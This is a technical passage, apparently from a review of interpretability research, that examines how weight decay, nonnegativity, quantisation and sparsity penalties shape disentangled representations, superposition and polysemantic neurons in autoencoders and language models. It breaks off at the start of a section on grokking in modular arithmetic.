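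But principal directions may not match the individual factors. If two independent factors have the same variance and affect the data along perpendicular directions, then any two perpendicular directions in their plane can serve as principal directions. The latents can then still mix the factors, even with unequal penalties.

In 2019 Locatello and colleagues proved that nonlinear models have a similar problem: disentanglement is impossible without supervision or assumptions about the model and the data. For example, rotating two independent, normally distributed factors by 45 degrees gives two new variables that are also independent and normal, and a model built on the new variables can generate the same data with the same probabilities. Factors with other distributions can be mixed in a similar way by converting them to normal variables, rotating those and converting back. Fitting the data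 better therefore cannot show which version is right. A weight penalty can help only if it is larger for the mixed version, and the L2 penalty on a linear layer is not.

### Why nonnegative activity makes mixing expensive

In the theory of Whittington and colleagues, two constraints inspired by biological neurons distinguish between otherwise equivalent representations. Activity cannot be negative, and the loss penalizes activity energy, the average sum of the squared activities. Let the factors $e_k$ be independent, with mean zero, variance $\sigma^2$ and values between $-a$ and $a$. The neurons respond linearly, with activities $z=Me+b$, where $M$ contains the mixing weights and $b$ the constant baselines.

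A neuron's baseline has to be high enough to keep its activity from going below zero. Independent factors can all take their least favourable values at once, so the lowest baseline that works for neuron $j$ is $a\sum_k|M_{jk}|$. The activity energy is then

$$\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2=\sigma^2\sum_{j,k}M_{jk}^2+a^2\sum_j\Big(\sum_k|M_{jk}|\Big)^2.$$

Rotating the neurons does not affect the first term. The second term squares the sum of each neuron's absolute mixing weights. For a given sum of squared weights, this term is smallest when every neuron has only one nonzero mixing weight. The baselines thus turn the squared penalty on activity into a penalty on mixing.

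For two factors spread uniformly over $[-1,1]$, the variance is $1/3$ and $a=1$:

| Mixing weights | Sum of squared weights | Baseline of each neuron | Activity energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ | 2 | 1.0 | 2.67 |
| $(0.8,-0.6)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ | 2 | 1.4 | 4.59 |

If activity could be negative, the neurons would need no baselines, and both versions would have an energy of 0.67. With nonnegative activity, rotating the aligned neurons by an angle $\theta$ gives an energy of $\frac83+2|\sin 2\theta|$. This function has a sharp corner at $\theta=0$, as an L1 penalty does at a weight of zero, so a small gradient from the rest of the loss does not move the neurons off the axes.

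Whittington and colleagues prove two theorems from this argument. The first shows that if the total variance of the neurons is fixed, each neuron encodes at most one factor in every lowest-energy representation. It does not guarantee that all the factors are represented, because a single active neuron that encodes one factor can also reach the minimum energy.

In Theorem 2, the network has access only to a mixture of the factors, $x=De$, which it must reproduce exactly through read-out weights $W$. If the columns of $D$ are perpendicular and equally long, and $\|W\|^2$ is fixed, the linear representations with the lowest energy have at most one factor per neuron, and every factor appears in at least one neuron. The condition on $D$ is approximately true when many observed variables are random mixtures of a few factors. For other mixtures, Whittington and colleagues argue only informally.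 They expect the pressure to separate factors to compete with the weight penalty, and to outweigh it when the penalty is weak.

Neither theorem limits the number of neurons per factor, because splitting a neuron into weaker copies leaves both the activity energy and the path norm unchanged. The theory therefore predicts modularity but not compactness.

### What the weight penalty contributes

The weight penalty in this theory prevents the activity from shrinking towards zero. Dividing all activities by ten and multiplying the read-out weights by ten leaves the predictions unchanged but cuts the activity energy a hundredfold. Without the penalty on the read-out weights, the network could keep rescaling in this way, and the difference in energy between aligned and mixed neurons would also shrink towards zero.

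Suppose the network in the table reads out both factors and scales its activities by $s$. For the aligned neurons, the energy is $\frac83s^2$ and the squared read-out weights sum to $2/s^2$. With a weight penalty of strength $1/12$, the best scale is $s=\frac12$, where the energy and the weight penalty each contribute 0.67, for a total of 1.33. The lowest total for the mixed neurons is 1.75. At any given scale, the two versions have the same squared weights, so the weight penalty itself never favours alignment, but it does keep the activity large enough for the energy to matter.

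Experiments with linear networks agree with this account. Whittington and colleagues mixed six independent, uniformly distributed factors with a random rotation and trained a network with one hidden layer of 188 neurons to predict linear combinations of the factors. The loss included penalties on squared activity, squared weights and negative activity. With all three penalties, each neuron carried information mainly about one factor. Removing any one of them left the factors entangled, as measured by the mutual information ratio over five training runs.

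The result also held in autoencoders with ten latents for six factors, whether the data were linear or nonlinear functions of the factors. Networks with five hidden ReLU layers separated the factors in every layer when the inputs were linear mixtures. When the researchers cubed the inputs, the early layers mixed the factors and the later ones separated them. All these networks were trained using Adam with an L2 penalty, so the results may not carry over to decoupled weight decay.

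### A counterexample and the corrected theorem

Theorem 2 as published in 2023 was wrong. It did not assume that the neurons respond linearly to the factors, and its proof ignored activity that the read-out weights cancel. Jacob Zavatone-Veth spotted the error, and the corrected 2026 version includes a counterexample.

The counterexample again uses two factors spread uniformly over $[-1,1]$. Four neurons compute the positive parts of $u$, $-u$, $v$ and $-v$, where $u=(e_1+e_2)/\sqrt2$ and $v=(e_1-e_2)/\sqrt2$. Their activity is never negative, so they need no baseline. Subtracting the second neuron from the first gives $u$, and subtracting the fourth from the third gives $v$. The network can reproduce the data exactly from $u$ and $v$, yet every neuron depends on both factors. The activity energy is the average of $u^2+v^2$, which is $2/3$, while the best linear representation with the same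 squared read-out weights has an energy of $4/3$. Whittington and colleagues also prove that no other nonnegative representation with these read-out weights has an energy below $2/3$.

Neurons that compute the positive parts of $e_1$, $-e_1$, $e_2$ and $-e_2$ also reach $2/3$, and each depends on one factor. Splitting every variable into its positive and negative parts therefore brings the rotation problem back, because the aligned and mixed versions tie again. An ordinary ReLU layer can compute either version.

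The corrected theorem holds for linear networks in which a penalty discourages negative activity. For nonlinear networks, the evidence is purely experimental. The autoencoders had only ten latents, too few for a fully split code, which would have needed twelve for the six factors. The deep supervised networks had at least 180 neurons in every layer and still separated the factors, which the theorem does not explain.

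### When the factors depend on each other

The formula for the baseline assumes that all factors can reach their extreme values together. If they cannot, neurons that mix factors may use less energy. Suppose that $e_1$ and $e_2$ are spread evenly over the diamond $|e_1|+|e_2|\le1$, so when one is at its limit the other must be zero. Neurons aligned with the factors need baselines of 1 and use 2.33 units of energy in total, while neurons rotated by 45 degrees need baselines of only 0.71 and use 1.33. The factors in this example are uncorrelated, so a lack of correlation is not enough to make alignment the lower-energy solution. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024), Dorrell and colleagues develop a general condition based on the joint range of the factors.

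Whittington and colleagues observed neurons mixing factors in a simulation of how rodents represent space. Their model had to predict the animal's location, the presence of an object and the best next move in small grid worlds. When the objects' positions varied from world to world, some neurons encoded location and others encoded position relative to an object. When every world had the same layout, the neurons' responses to location warped around the objects. Without the nonnegativity constraint, the two kinds of neurons did not emerge even when the objects' positions varied. In natural data many combinations of factors never occur, so a network may benefit from mixing them however strongly one penalises its weights.

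### Penalties on sparsity

ReLUs make activity sparse as well as nonnegative, but sparsity does not seem to be what separates the factors, because sparsity constraints did not disentangle the six factors mentioned earlier. Whittington and colleagues tried an L1 penalty on activity at various strengths and explain its failure geometrically. Two independent, uniformly distributed factors fill a square. The points at which the absolute activities of two neurons have a given sum form a diamond. The square fits best into the diamond after a 45-degree turn, which mixes the factors completely.

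The size of the effect depends on how the factors are distributed. For two uniform factors on $[-1,1]$, the average sum of absolute activities is 1 for aligned neurons and 0.94 for neurons rotated by 45 degrees, so an L1 penalty slightly favours mixing. If each factor is instead zero 90% of the time and otherwise $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the averages are 0.20 for aligned neurons and 0.27 for rotated ones, so the penalty favours alignment. Both calculations allow negative activity. If activity must be nonnegative and linear in the factors, its average equals the baseline, and an L1 penalty favours alignment for the uniform factors too.

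Categories resemble the rare factors because only one is present at a time. When Whittington and colleagues trained an autoencoder on six categories instead of six independent factors, both an L1 penalty on activity and their own constraints separated the categories. This helps explain why the L1 penalty in sparse autoencoders can be useful for language models, whose features are absent from most inputs, even though the same penalty fails on factors that are always present.

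An L1 penalty on the weights did not disentangle the six factors either. In the example with colour and shape, this penalty is lower for aligned neurons, whose absolute weights sum to 2, than for rotated ones, whose absolute weights sum to 2.8, but the inputs in that example were the factors themselves. In the experiment, the inputs were a random rotation of the factors and the outputs were random combinations of them, so a neuron with few nonzero weights would be tied to particular inputs or outputs rather than to a factor.

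The tasks that a network learns can determine which axes its features align with. In *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning*, Fumero, Wenzel and colleagues (2023) trained one network on many classification tasks, such as whether an image shows a big object on the left. Each task depended on only a few factors and had its own linear classifier on the shared features, with an L1 penalty on the classifier's weights. If a task depends only on colour, its classifier needs weights of $(1,0)$ when the features are aligned and $(0.8,0.6)$ after the 37-degree rotation. The squared weights sum to 1 in both cases, but the sum of absolute weights, which the L1 penalty measures, rises from 1 to 1.4.

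A task that depends equally on colour and shape would have the opposite effect, because a single feature combining the two would serve it best. The proof by Fumero and colleagues therefore requires tasks that use sufficiently varied subsets of the factors.

The DCI score measures disentanglement by how much a predictor of each factor relies on each feature. On 18 tasks about images of simple shapes, the score was 27.8 out of 100 without penalties and 71.9 with the L1 penalty. With the L1 penalty alone, features could still be duplicates or fragments of one another. Adding a penalty that encouraged tasks to reuse the same features raised the score to 98.8, but too much of it made the features collapse into a few clusters. On other randomly drawn tasks using Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated images of objects in a room, the two penalties together raised DCI from 44.4 to 87.7, while accuracy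 stayed at about 96%. The method needs labelled tasks, so it does not contradict the impossibility result for unsupervised learning.

### Stronger weight penalties on Shapes3D

Shapes3D contains 480,000 images that vary in six known factors: floor colour, wall colour, object colour, object shape, object size and camera angle. Whittington and colleagues used it to test a variational autoencoder (VAE), which encodes each image as a range of likely latent values. A term in the VAE's loss already limits activity by pulling these ranges towards a standard normal distribution. The researchers added a ReLU to keep the latents' average values nonnegative and an L2 penalty on the decoder's fully connected layers.

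The mutual information gap rose as the weight penalty increased from 0.01 to 1. The scores were generally higher than those of the β-VAE, a standard method that strengthens the pull towards the normal distribution instead. The same pattern appeared on a second image set with five factors. Adding a ReLU to the β-VAE also improved its score, as one would expect if nonnegativity matters.

These results show that a stronger weight penalty can increase disentanglement in a nonlinear network, at least when combined with a ReLU and a limit on activity. The theory does not explain this trend, because for a linear network with a suitable mixture of factors it predicts perfect alignment at any positive penalty strength. For other mixtures, it suggests that weak penalties are safer.

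### The quantised-latent autoencoder

Hsu and colleagues ran the most detailed test of removing weight decay. Their quantised-latent autoencoder rounds each latent to one of ten learned values. They trained it with AdamW on four image sets, choosing an unusually strong weight decay for each. The sets were Shapes3D, MPI3D (photographs of a robot arm), Falcor3D (one scene under different lighting and camera positions) and Isaac3D (computer-generated images of a robot arm). The table gives InfoM, which measures modularity, and image reconstruction quality in decibels, where higher is better.

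| Image set | InfoM, with decay | InfoM, no decay | Quality, with decay | Quality, no decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.95 | 0.69 | 32.9 | 37.5 |
| MPI3D | 0.61 | 0.51 | 37.2 | 37.7 |
| Falcor3D | 0.71 | 0.65 | 29.4 | 29.6 |
| Isaac3D | 0.78 | 0.66 | 40.4 | 40.9 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.63 | | |

The 95% confidence intervals for InfoM with and without weight decay do not overlap on any of the four datasets. The dataset with the largest gain in InfoM also had the largest loss of reconstruction quality. On Shapes3D, the 4.6-decibel difference means the squared reconstruction error was almost three times as high with decay, although Hsu and colleagues considered the images nearly perfect in both cases.

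Weight decay mainly affected how well the latents separated the factors. Removing it lowered the average compactness score only from 0.50 to 0.48, and the score for how well a linear model can predict the factors from the latents from 0.84 to 0.81. Information about the factors was almost as accessible without decay, but more latents mixed several factors. The modularity part of DCI, which does not rely on estimates of mutual information, also fell from 0.59 to 0.49.

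Weight decay was not enough without the rounding. An ordinary autoencoder had an average InfoM of only 0.40, even with the best of the four decay settings Hsu and colleagues tried, from 0 to 0.1. The rotation argument applies exactly to this network, despite its nonlinear layers, because the encoder ends with a linear map and the decoder begins with one. Rotating the latents between these maps therefore changes neither the output nor the sum of squared weights. Rounding each latent separately prevents such free rotation, because a rotated grid no longer matches the allowed values. With rounding but no decay, InfoM was 0.63. An autoencoder with constraints like those of Whittington and colleagues reached 0.54.

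Rounding still leaves an enormous number of ways to assign codes to images. Suppose two factors and two latents each take ten values. There are about $10^{158}$ ways to pair the 100 possible images with the 100 codes, but only about $2.6\times10^{13}$ of them give each latent its own factor. A flexible enough decoder could reproduce the images from any pairing. Hsu and colleagues conjecture that the simplest mapping from codes to images is close to the process that generated the data, and that weight decay favours simple mappings. A decoder can be simpler if a given value of a latent always means the same thing, such as a red wall.

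They did not test this conjecture directly, and they admit, "we do not understand why our method performs as well as it does". They suggest studying how weight decay changes the way the data spread over the latent codes.

The effective learning rate is another possible explanation. Nearly every convolution in the encoder and decoder feeds a leaky ReLU followed by a normalisation layer, so weight decay on these convolutions mainly makes the direction of the weights change faster. The fully connected layers around the latents have no normalisation, so decay can act as an ordinary penalty on them. Applying decay to only one of the two groups of layers could help distinguish these explanations.

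Hsu and colleagues also tried adding an L1 penalty on the weights, with and without weight decay, and switching decay on only halfway through training. They list both among the variations that brought little or no improvement or made the results worse. The second result may mean that decay has to act while the network's code is still forming, but they do not report the scores.

Strong weight decay had a weaker effect on a second model with the same rounding, a generative adversarial network (GAN). In this model, a generator turns randomly chosen codes into images, a critic compares them with real images, and an encoder tries to recover the codes. Average InfoM was 0.63 with decay and 0.61 without. Most of the difference came from Shapes3D, where the model scored 0.73 with decay and 0.66 without. On MPI3D and Falcor3D, scores were slightly higher without decay.

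The benchmarks may also make the method look better than it is, because their factors take a limited number of discrete values, as the latents do, and their images contain almost no noise. Hsu and colleagues raise this concern themselves and call for tests with continuous factors.

### Penalising interactions directly

Later work reached higher scores by penalising mixing in the decoder more directly. *Tripod* (Hsu, Ibn Hamid and colleagues, 2024) rounds the latents to twelve fixed values and adds two penalties. One discourages statistical dependence between the latents. The other penalises the decoder's mixed second derivatives, $\partial^2 g/\partial z_i\,\partial z_j$ for $i\ne j$, to discourage interactions, where changing one latent alters the effect of another on the decoder's activations.

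An earlier form of the interaction penalty had the same weakness as an activity penalty without a weight penalty. The network could lower it by scaling the latents up or the decoder's activations down, without removing any interaction. Hsu, Ibn Hamid and colleagues fixed this by dividing the mixed derivatives by the total of all second derivatives, after adjusting for the spread of each latent, so that rescaling has no effect. They also retrained the quantised-latent autoencoder with a newer network architecture:

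| Model | Average InfoM | InfoM on Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised-latent autoencoder | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Tripod with the older forms of its components | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Tripod | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Tripod without the interaction penalty | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Tripod without the independence penalty | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Tripod with 144 values per latent | 0.56 | 0.69 |

The quantised-latent autoencoder scored lower here than in the original study (0.68 against 0.76), so its results depend on architecture and training details. The researchers tuned weight decay only for that model, trying values from $10^{-8}$ to 1, and tuned the two new penalties for Tripod. High modularity therefore does not require a carefully chosen weight decay. Coarse rounding mattered more in this comparison than either added penalty, since allowing 144 values per latent instead of twelve lowered InfoM by 0.22.

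## Weight decay and features that share dimensions

The disentanglement experiments usually gave a model at least as many latents as there were factors to separate, but a language model probably represents far more features than it has dimensions, so some features have to share dimensions. Weight decay can make such a network drop features until the rest fit without overlapping, or it can change which features overlap. Experiments on small autoencoders show both effects, and the outcome seems to depend on whether the features occur together in the data.

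### The toy autoencoder

The basic model comes from Elhage and colleagues. Its input $x$ lists the strengths of $n$ features, most of which are zero on any one example. A matrix $W$ compresses them into $m$ numbers, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and the transpose of the same matrix reads them back out:

$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b).$$

Column $w_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$. For a single feature, the output is

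$$\hat x_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2x_i+\sum_{j\ne i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_j+b_i\Big).$$

The first term is the feature itself, scaled by the squared length of its vector. The sum is interference from the other features, and a slightly negative bias lets the ReLU remove small amounts of it. The vector's length is close to 1 for a well-represented feature and zero for a dropped one.

Without a weight penalty, storing an extra rare feature adds very little error. Suppose two independent features each appear with probability $p$, at strengths uniform between 0 and 2, so their mean squared strength is $4/3$. If the network stores only the first, ignoring the second adds about $\frac43p$ to the squared error. If it also stores the second, in the direction opposite to the first, errors occur only when both features appear, and they add $\frac43p^2$. For $p=0.01$, storing the second feature removes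 an error of 0.0133 and adds one of 0.00013. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, use a comparison of this kind to show that some superposition is always better than none when features are rare and independent.

A layer can still be too narrow for all its features. Guo and colleagues trained the model without a weight penalty on 10,000 equally common features, about 50 active at a time. In narrow layers the features split into two groups, one with vectors of substantial length and the other with vectors near zero, although nothing in the data distinguished them. Ignoring a feature adds the same error at any width, while interference shrinks as the layer gets wider. The two balance at a critical width that grows like $E\ln(n/E)$, where $n$ is the number of features and $E$ is the average number active at a time. For these data the formula gives 265, up to a constant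 factor. Above the critical width the network stores every feature, and below it the network still stores more features than it has dimensions.

### A threshold for rare features

A weight penalty adds a cost for every feature that the network stores. Take one feature with no interference and no bias, and write $s=\|w\|^2$. The output is $s\,x$, so with a penalty of $\lambda s$ (without the usual half) the quantity to minimise is

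$$\tfrac43\,p\,(1-s)^2+\lambda s.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$s=1-\frac{3\lambda}{8p},$$

or $s=0$ when $p$ is below $3\lambda/8$. As in a product of two matrices, the feature passes through weights twice, so the squared penalty is linear in the strength $s$ and can remove the feature completely.

With $\lambda=0.01$, the threshold is a frequency of 0.375%:

| Share of inputs with the feature | Squared length $s$ | Length of the vector |
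|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 1% | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 0.4% | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 0.3% | 0 | 0 |

Word frequencies in natural language are roughly proportional to $1/i$, where $i$ is a word's rank. If 1,000 features follow this pattern and one is active on average, a penalty of 0.01 leaves 35 of them, a penalty of 0.001 leaves 356, and a penalty of 0.0001 leaves them all. These counts don't depend on the number of dimensions, but interference would lower them, because storing a feature that overlaps with others reduces the error by less.

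This calculation is only an illustration. The experiments below on independent features use a version of AdamW with decoupled decay, so a feature's frequency affects the balance between error and decay differently, and one cannot substitute the decay coefficient for $\lambda$.

### Decay coefficients from −1 to 1

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore trained the toy model on 1,000 independent features with layers of 10 to 100 dimensions. They varied the decay coefficient $\gamma$ from −1 to 1 and how steeply the feature frequencies fell with rank. They counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than one half. With strong decay, the network represented about as many features as it had dimensions, mostly the most frequent ones. With small or negative $\gamma$, it represented nearly all of them, up to a hundred times the number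 of dimensions. The pattern held for all the frequency distributions they tried.

The negative settings are not weight decay in reverse, which would make the vectors grow forever. When $\gamma$ is negative, the extra update changes the length of each vector by

$$\Delta\|w_i\|=\eta\,|\gamma|\,(1-\|w_i\|).$$

Vectors shorter than 1 grow and longer ones shrink, which pushes the network to represent every feature, however rare. The runs with negative $\gamma$ therefore do not show what happens without weight decay. None of the ten values of $\gamma$ is zero, and the nearest are about −0.11 and 0.11.

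Guo and colleagues' experiments partly fill this gap, since their loss contained no penalty. For 1,000 features with one active on average, their formula gives a critical width of about 7, while the narrowest layer here had 10 dimensions. The formula assumes many active features with equal frequencies, and unequal frequencies raise the critical width. Still, it suggests that weight decay, more than a shortage of dimensions, removed most of the missing features.

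Weight decay can also remove features that would have fitted without overlap. The networks came closest to the ideal of $m$ perpendicular features at a decay coefficient near 0.5. When the coefficient was close to 1 and feature frequencies fell steeply with rank, the networks sometimes represented fewer than $m$ features, or stopped gaining features as they got wider. The threshold argument predicts this, because representing a feature that is too rare raises the penalty by more than it lowers the error, even if a dimension is free.

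For the surviving features, having fewer neighbours means less sharing. One measure of sharing, due to Elhage and colleagues, is

$$D_i=\frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j(w_i\cdot w_j)^2},$$

which is 1 for a feature at right angles to all others and $\frac12$ for each member of an opposed pair. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features and found that these shares added up to almost exactly the number of dimensions. If the same is true under weight decay, 1,000 features in 50 dimensions have an average share of 0.05, and 50 survivors could have a full dimension each.

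Even a feature with a dimension to itself may not have its own neuron. The toy model's hidden layer is linear, so rotations don't change the penalty here either, and a network without superposition can still spread each feature over all $m$ neurons.

### The loss from missing features

Under strong decay, nearly all the error in Liu, Liu and Gore's networks came from features that the network did not represent. The loss was close to

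$$\tfrac43\sum_{\text{missing }i}p_i.$$

If feature $i$ is active with frequency proportional to $1/i$ and one feature is active on average, a network that stores only the ten most frequent features has a loss of 0.81. Storing the top hundred takes ten times as many dimensions but only halves the loss, to 0.41.

When the network stores everything, the loss comes from overlaps instead. It is impossible to keep $n$ vectors of length 1 at right angles in fewer than $n$ dimensions, and the dot product of at least one pair must be as large as

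$$\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\qquad\text{for } n\gg m.$$

The squared error from such overlaps is proportional to $1/m$, so a layer ten times as wide has about a tenth of the loss. Liu, Liu and Gore found this scaling for a wide range of frequency distributions. At equal width, networks with more superposition had lower losses. In this model, weight decay makes the remaining features easier to tell apart but worsens the network's performance, mainly on rare features.

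### Why language models still have superposition

Liu, Liu and Gore found many overlapping features in four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The toy model might lead one to expect few, because developers usually train language models with weight decay. The researchers treated each token as a feature and its row in the output matrix as its vector. The vocabularies had tens of thousands of tokens and the models had at most a few thousand dimensions, but no row was close to zero, so some rows had to overlap. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions.

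They did not study the cause but suggest two possibilities. The first is the cross-entropy loss. A language model converts its scores for all tokens into probabilities that add up to one, so it has to give wrong tokens low scores. The vector of a rare token helps with this even when the token does not appear, and it receives a gradient at every position in the text. In the toy model, an absent feature with a zero vector causes no error, and nothing counteracts decay until the feature appears.

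The second is that language models have more room for features, though this alone does not explain the difference. In $m$ dimensions, about $m^2/2$ vectors can in principle all have the smallest possible overlap, so a model with 1,000 dimensions has room for about 500,000. But a toy network with 100 dimensions had room for about 5,000 such vectors and only 1,000 features to store, and strong decay still removed most of the features.

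The toy models also underwent more decay than Kobayashi and colleagues' language models. The product of peak learning rate, decay coefficient and number of steps is about 22 for the toy models with the smallest positive coefficient and 200 for those with the largest, compared with about 10 for the language models at a weight decay of 0.1.

It is unclear how much the output matrix reveals about the rest of a model. A language model has to be able to predict every token, so every token probably has a nonzero vector in that matrix, regardless of what happens to more abstract features in the middle layers. Shi and colleagues similarly note that the loss-scaling exponent fitted to language models, 0.91, is close to the toy model's value of 1, but that this match does not establish which mechanism produces the scaling.

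Liu, Liu and Gore expect weight decay to suppress superposition in language models too, but they did not test this by varying decay in a language model. They propose encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones. If they are right, the training settings that give the lowest loss for a given width also give the most overlap between features.

### Words that occur together

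The features in these experiments were independent. Prieto and colleagues also used the same autoencoder on Wikipedia text, where words do not occur independently. They recorded, for each example, which of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words, appeared in a stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs.

When features are correlated, interference can help. Suppose two words always appear together and the network represents both in the same direction, with vectors of length 0.71. Each word contributes $0.71^2=0.5$ to its own output and the other word supplies the remaining 0.5, so both outputs are correct. The squared lengths add up to 1, compared with 2 for two perpendicular vectors of length 1, so an L2 penalty favours sharing a direction. However, if only one of the words were present, the network would output 0.5 for both.

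The saving is large for a whole vocabulary. If the network relies on the ReLU to filter out interference, each represented word needs a vector of length about 1, and the total squared norm is about the number of words. If it instead projects the data onto the $m$ directions in which they vary most, $W^\top W$ is a projection matrix of rank $m$, and the total squared norm is

$$\|W\|^2=\mathrm{tr}(W^\top W)=m.$$

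For 10,000 words, the projection uses 800 dimensions instead of up to 10,000. It works well if a limited number of shared patterns accounts for most of the variation in the words.

Prieto and colleagues mapped the word vectors with UMAP, which places similar vectors near each other in the plane. With 200 dimensions, the words formed clear clusters by topic, such as sports or personal names. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions, where the network had more room to separate the words, and returned when the researchers added weight decay. In a wider comparison, a decay of 4 kept the clusters visible over a larger range of layer sizes. The evidence for decay's effect comes mostly from these maps, which show how words group together but do not measure how many words share directions.

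In this setting decay reorganises superposition rather than removing it. Both this result and the one for independent features could arise because decay pushes a nonlinear network towards the linear solution, which keeps the $m$ directions of greatest variance at a squared norm of only $m$. When features are independent and rare, those directions are the $m$ most frequent features, and the network drops the others. When words occur in groups, the directions follow the groups, and many words share each direction. One could test this explanation by training networks at several strengths of decay on data with the same word frequencies but different amounts of correlation.

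The clusters help interpretability in some ways. In some of the networks, the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, and a linear decoder could recover them almost perfectly ($R^2=0.98$), although none was at right angles to the others. Ivanov and colleagues argue that researchers should distinguish this meaningful sharing from incidental sharing, in which unrelated features use the same dimensions because they rarely appear together. A tool that looks for a separate direction for every word would miss the circle.

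But words that the network reconstructed poorly ($R^2$ below 0.3) still formed clusters by topic, so a sensible position on the map does not mean that the network represents the word accurately. For example, the network hardly reconstructed "Beatles" at all when it was the only word in the input, but $R^2$ was above 0.5 in real text, where the band members' names often appear nearby. Other words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the validation examples that contained it. Someone reading the direction for "Beatles" would therefore partly be detecting the topic and not the word.

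*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports that stronger decay confined the solutions learned by networks trained on several tasks at once to fewer directions in weight space, which also suggests denser sharing. With coefficients between 0.1 and 1.0, networks with three tasks needed about four to six principal components and networks with two tasks about five to eight. Weaker decay raised both numbers. Because these directions are in weight space, the result does not show that feature directions in the activations overlap more.

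### Polysemantic neurons in a layer with room to spare

Neurons can become polysemantic because a layer has too few dimensions, but *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that this can also happen by chance in a layer with more than enough neurons for all the features. Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity, and one of its causes is a penalty meant to make activity sparse.

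The post *Incidental polysemanticity* describes an autoencoder like the toy model, with an L1 penalty on the hidden activations. Each feature starts with small random weights to all the neurons. The reconstruction loss increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty subtracts a fixed amount. If a step adds 10% and subtracts 0.04, a weight of 0.5 grows to 0.51, but a weight of 0.3 shrinks to 0.29. As the feature's reconstruction improves, the growth rate falls and more weights start to shrink, until the feature is left on only the neuron that happened to have the largest weight at the start.

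Two features can share a neuron. If both weights are positive, each feature also activates the other's output, and the loss pushes them apart. If one weight is $+1$ and the other $-1$, the unwanted output is negative and the final ReLU sets it to zero, so nothing separates the pair as long as the two features never appear together.

The expected number of such collisions is easy to estimate. With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, there are about $n^2/2$ pairs, a share $1/m$ of them land on the same neuron, and half of those have opposite signs:

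$$\text{collisions}\approx\frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, this gives 2.5 polysemantic neurons, even though about 900 neurons remain unused. The number in Lecomte and colleagues' experiments matched their prediction. A layer ten times wider would have a tenth as many polysemantic neurons, but chance collisions disappear much more slowly than they would if a lack of neurons were the only problem.

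The L1 activation penalty is also useful because it aligns features with neurons. Without it, as Lecomte pointed out in a discussion of the post, the code would be rotationally symmetric, so individual neurons would have no special role. But the penalty aligns features with neurons before training has determined which features share a neuron. Elhage and colleagues had listed L1 penalties on activations among the promising ways to control superposition, but this result suggests that such penalties can leave some neurons polysemantic even when superposition is unnecessary. Random noise in the neurons' activity can have the same effect.

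### Biases and the choice of minimum

Networks with the same loss can differ greatly in how many of their neurons are monosemantic. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, compressed 512 sparse features into 64 dimensions with a fixed random matrix and trained a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover them. To score a neuron, they activated one feature at a time and divided the neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all features. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if its score was above 0.999.

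Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss, but higher rates gave many more monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. These neurons had clearly negative biases, which filter out interference from other features, while the most polysemantic neurons had positive biases.

Jermyn and colleagues therefore started all biases near −1. At that level no neuron fires and the loss has no gradient, so they applied weight decay to the biases alone. This moved the biases slowly towards zero until neurons began to respond. They switched the decay off for the second half of training, so the final network was a minimum of the original loss. Networks trained this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, with about the same loss as before.

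Here, weight decay controls when the neurons start to learn rather than penalising the finished solution. If each step multiplies a bias by 0.999, the bias takes about 2,100 steps to go from −1 to −0.125, where its magnitude matches the typical size of a neuron's input at the start of training. At 0.9999 per step, it takes about 21,000 steps. Rare features take longer to learn, so if the decay is too fast, most of the negative bias is gone before the network has learned them. Slower decay gave more monosemantic neurons when features were very rare, and on a harder task that required the network to output the features' absolute values.

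They also compared their method with an L1 penalty on the activations. At its best strength, the penalty gave about as many monosemantic neurons as their method but a slightly higher loss. When the penalty was too weak, the neurons stayed polysemantic, and when it was too strong, the network performed worse on its task.

Even the best networks kept some polysemantic neurons, about as many as they had input dimensions (65 for 64 dimensions, for example). Together these neurons compute a rough linear copy of the features, which the monosemantic neurons then refine. Monosemantic neurons became rare once the number of active features approached the number of input dimensions, and almost vanished at twice that number. With 256 to 512 neurons for the 512 features, the negative biases still produced more monosemantic neurons, but the loss was slightly higher. Real language models may well have fewer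 neurons than features, in which case making their neurons more monosemantic would also raise the loss.

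## Weight decay and the sparse solutions found on modular arithmetic

Small networks trained on modular arithmetic are among the few trained networks whose exact algorithm researchers know, which makes it easier to tell what weight decay has done to their features. In these networks, weight decay can replace a memorised table with a general rule. The features of that rule are sparse in the wave frequencies they use, not in the neurons.

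### Generalisation long after memorisation

Modular addition wraps around like a clock, so 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on part of the table for operations like this and tested them on the rest. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol, so it had to learn any structure from the table alone. In their best-known run, which used half the table for division modulo 97 as training data, the network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps. It showed little sign of generalising before step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get the held-out entries right. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation grokking.

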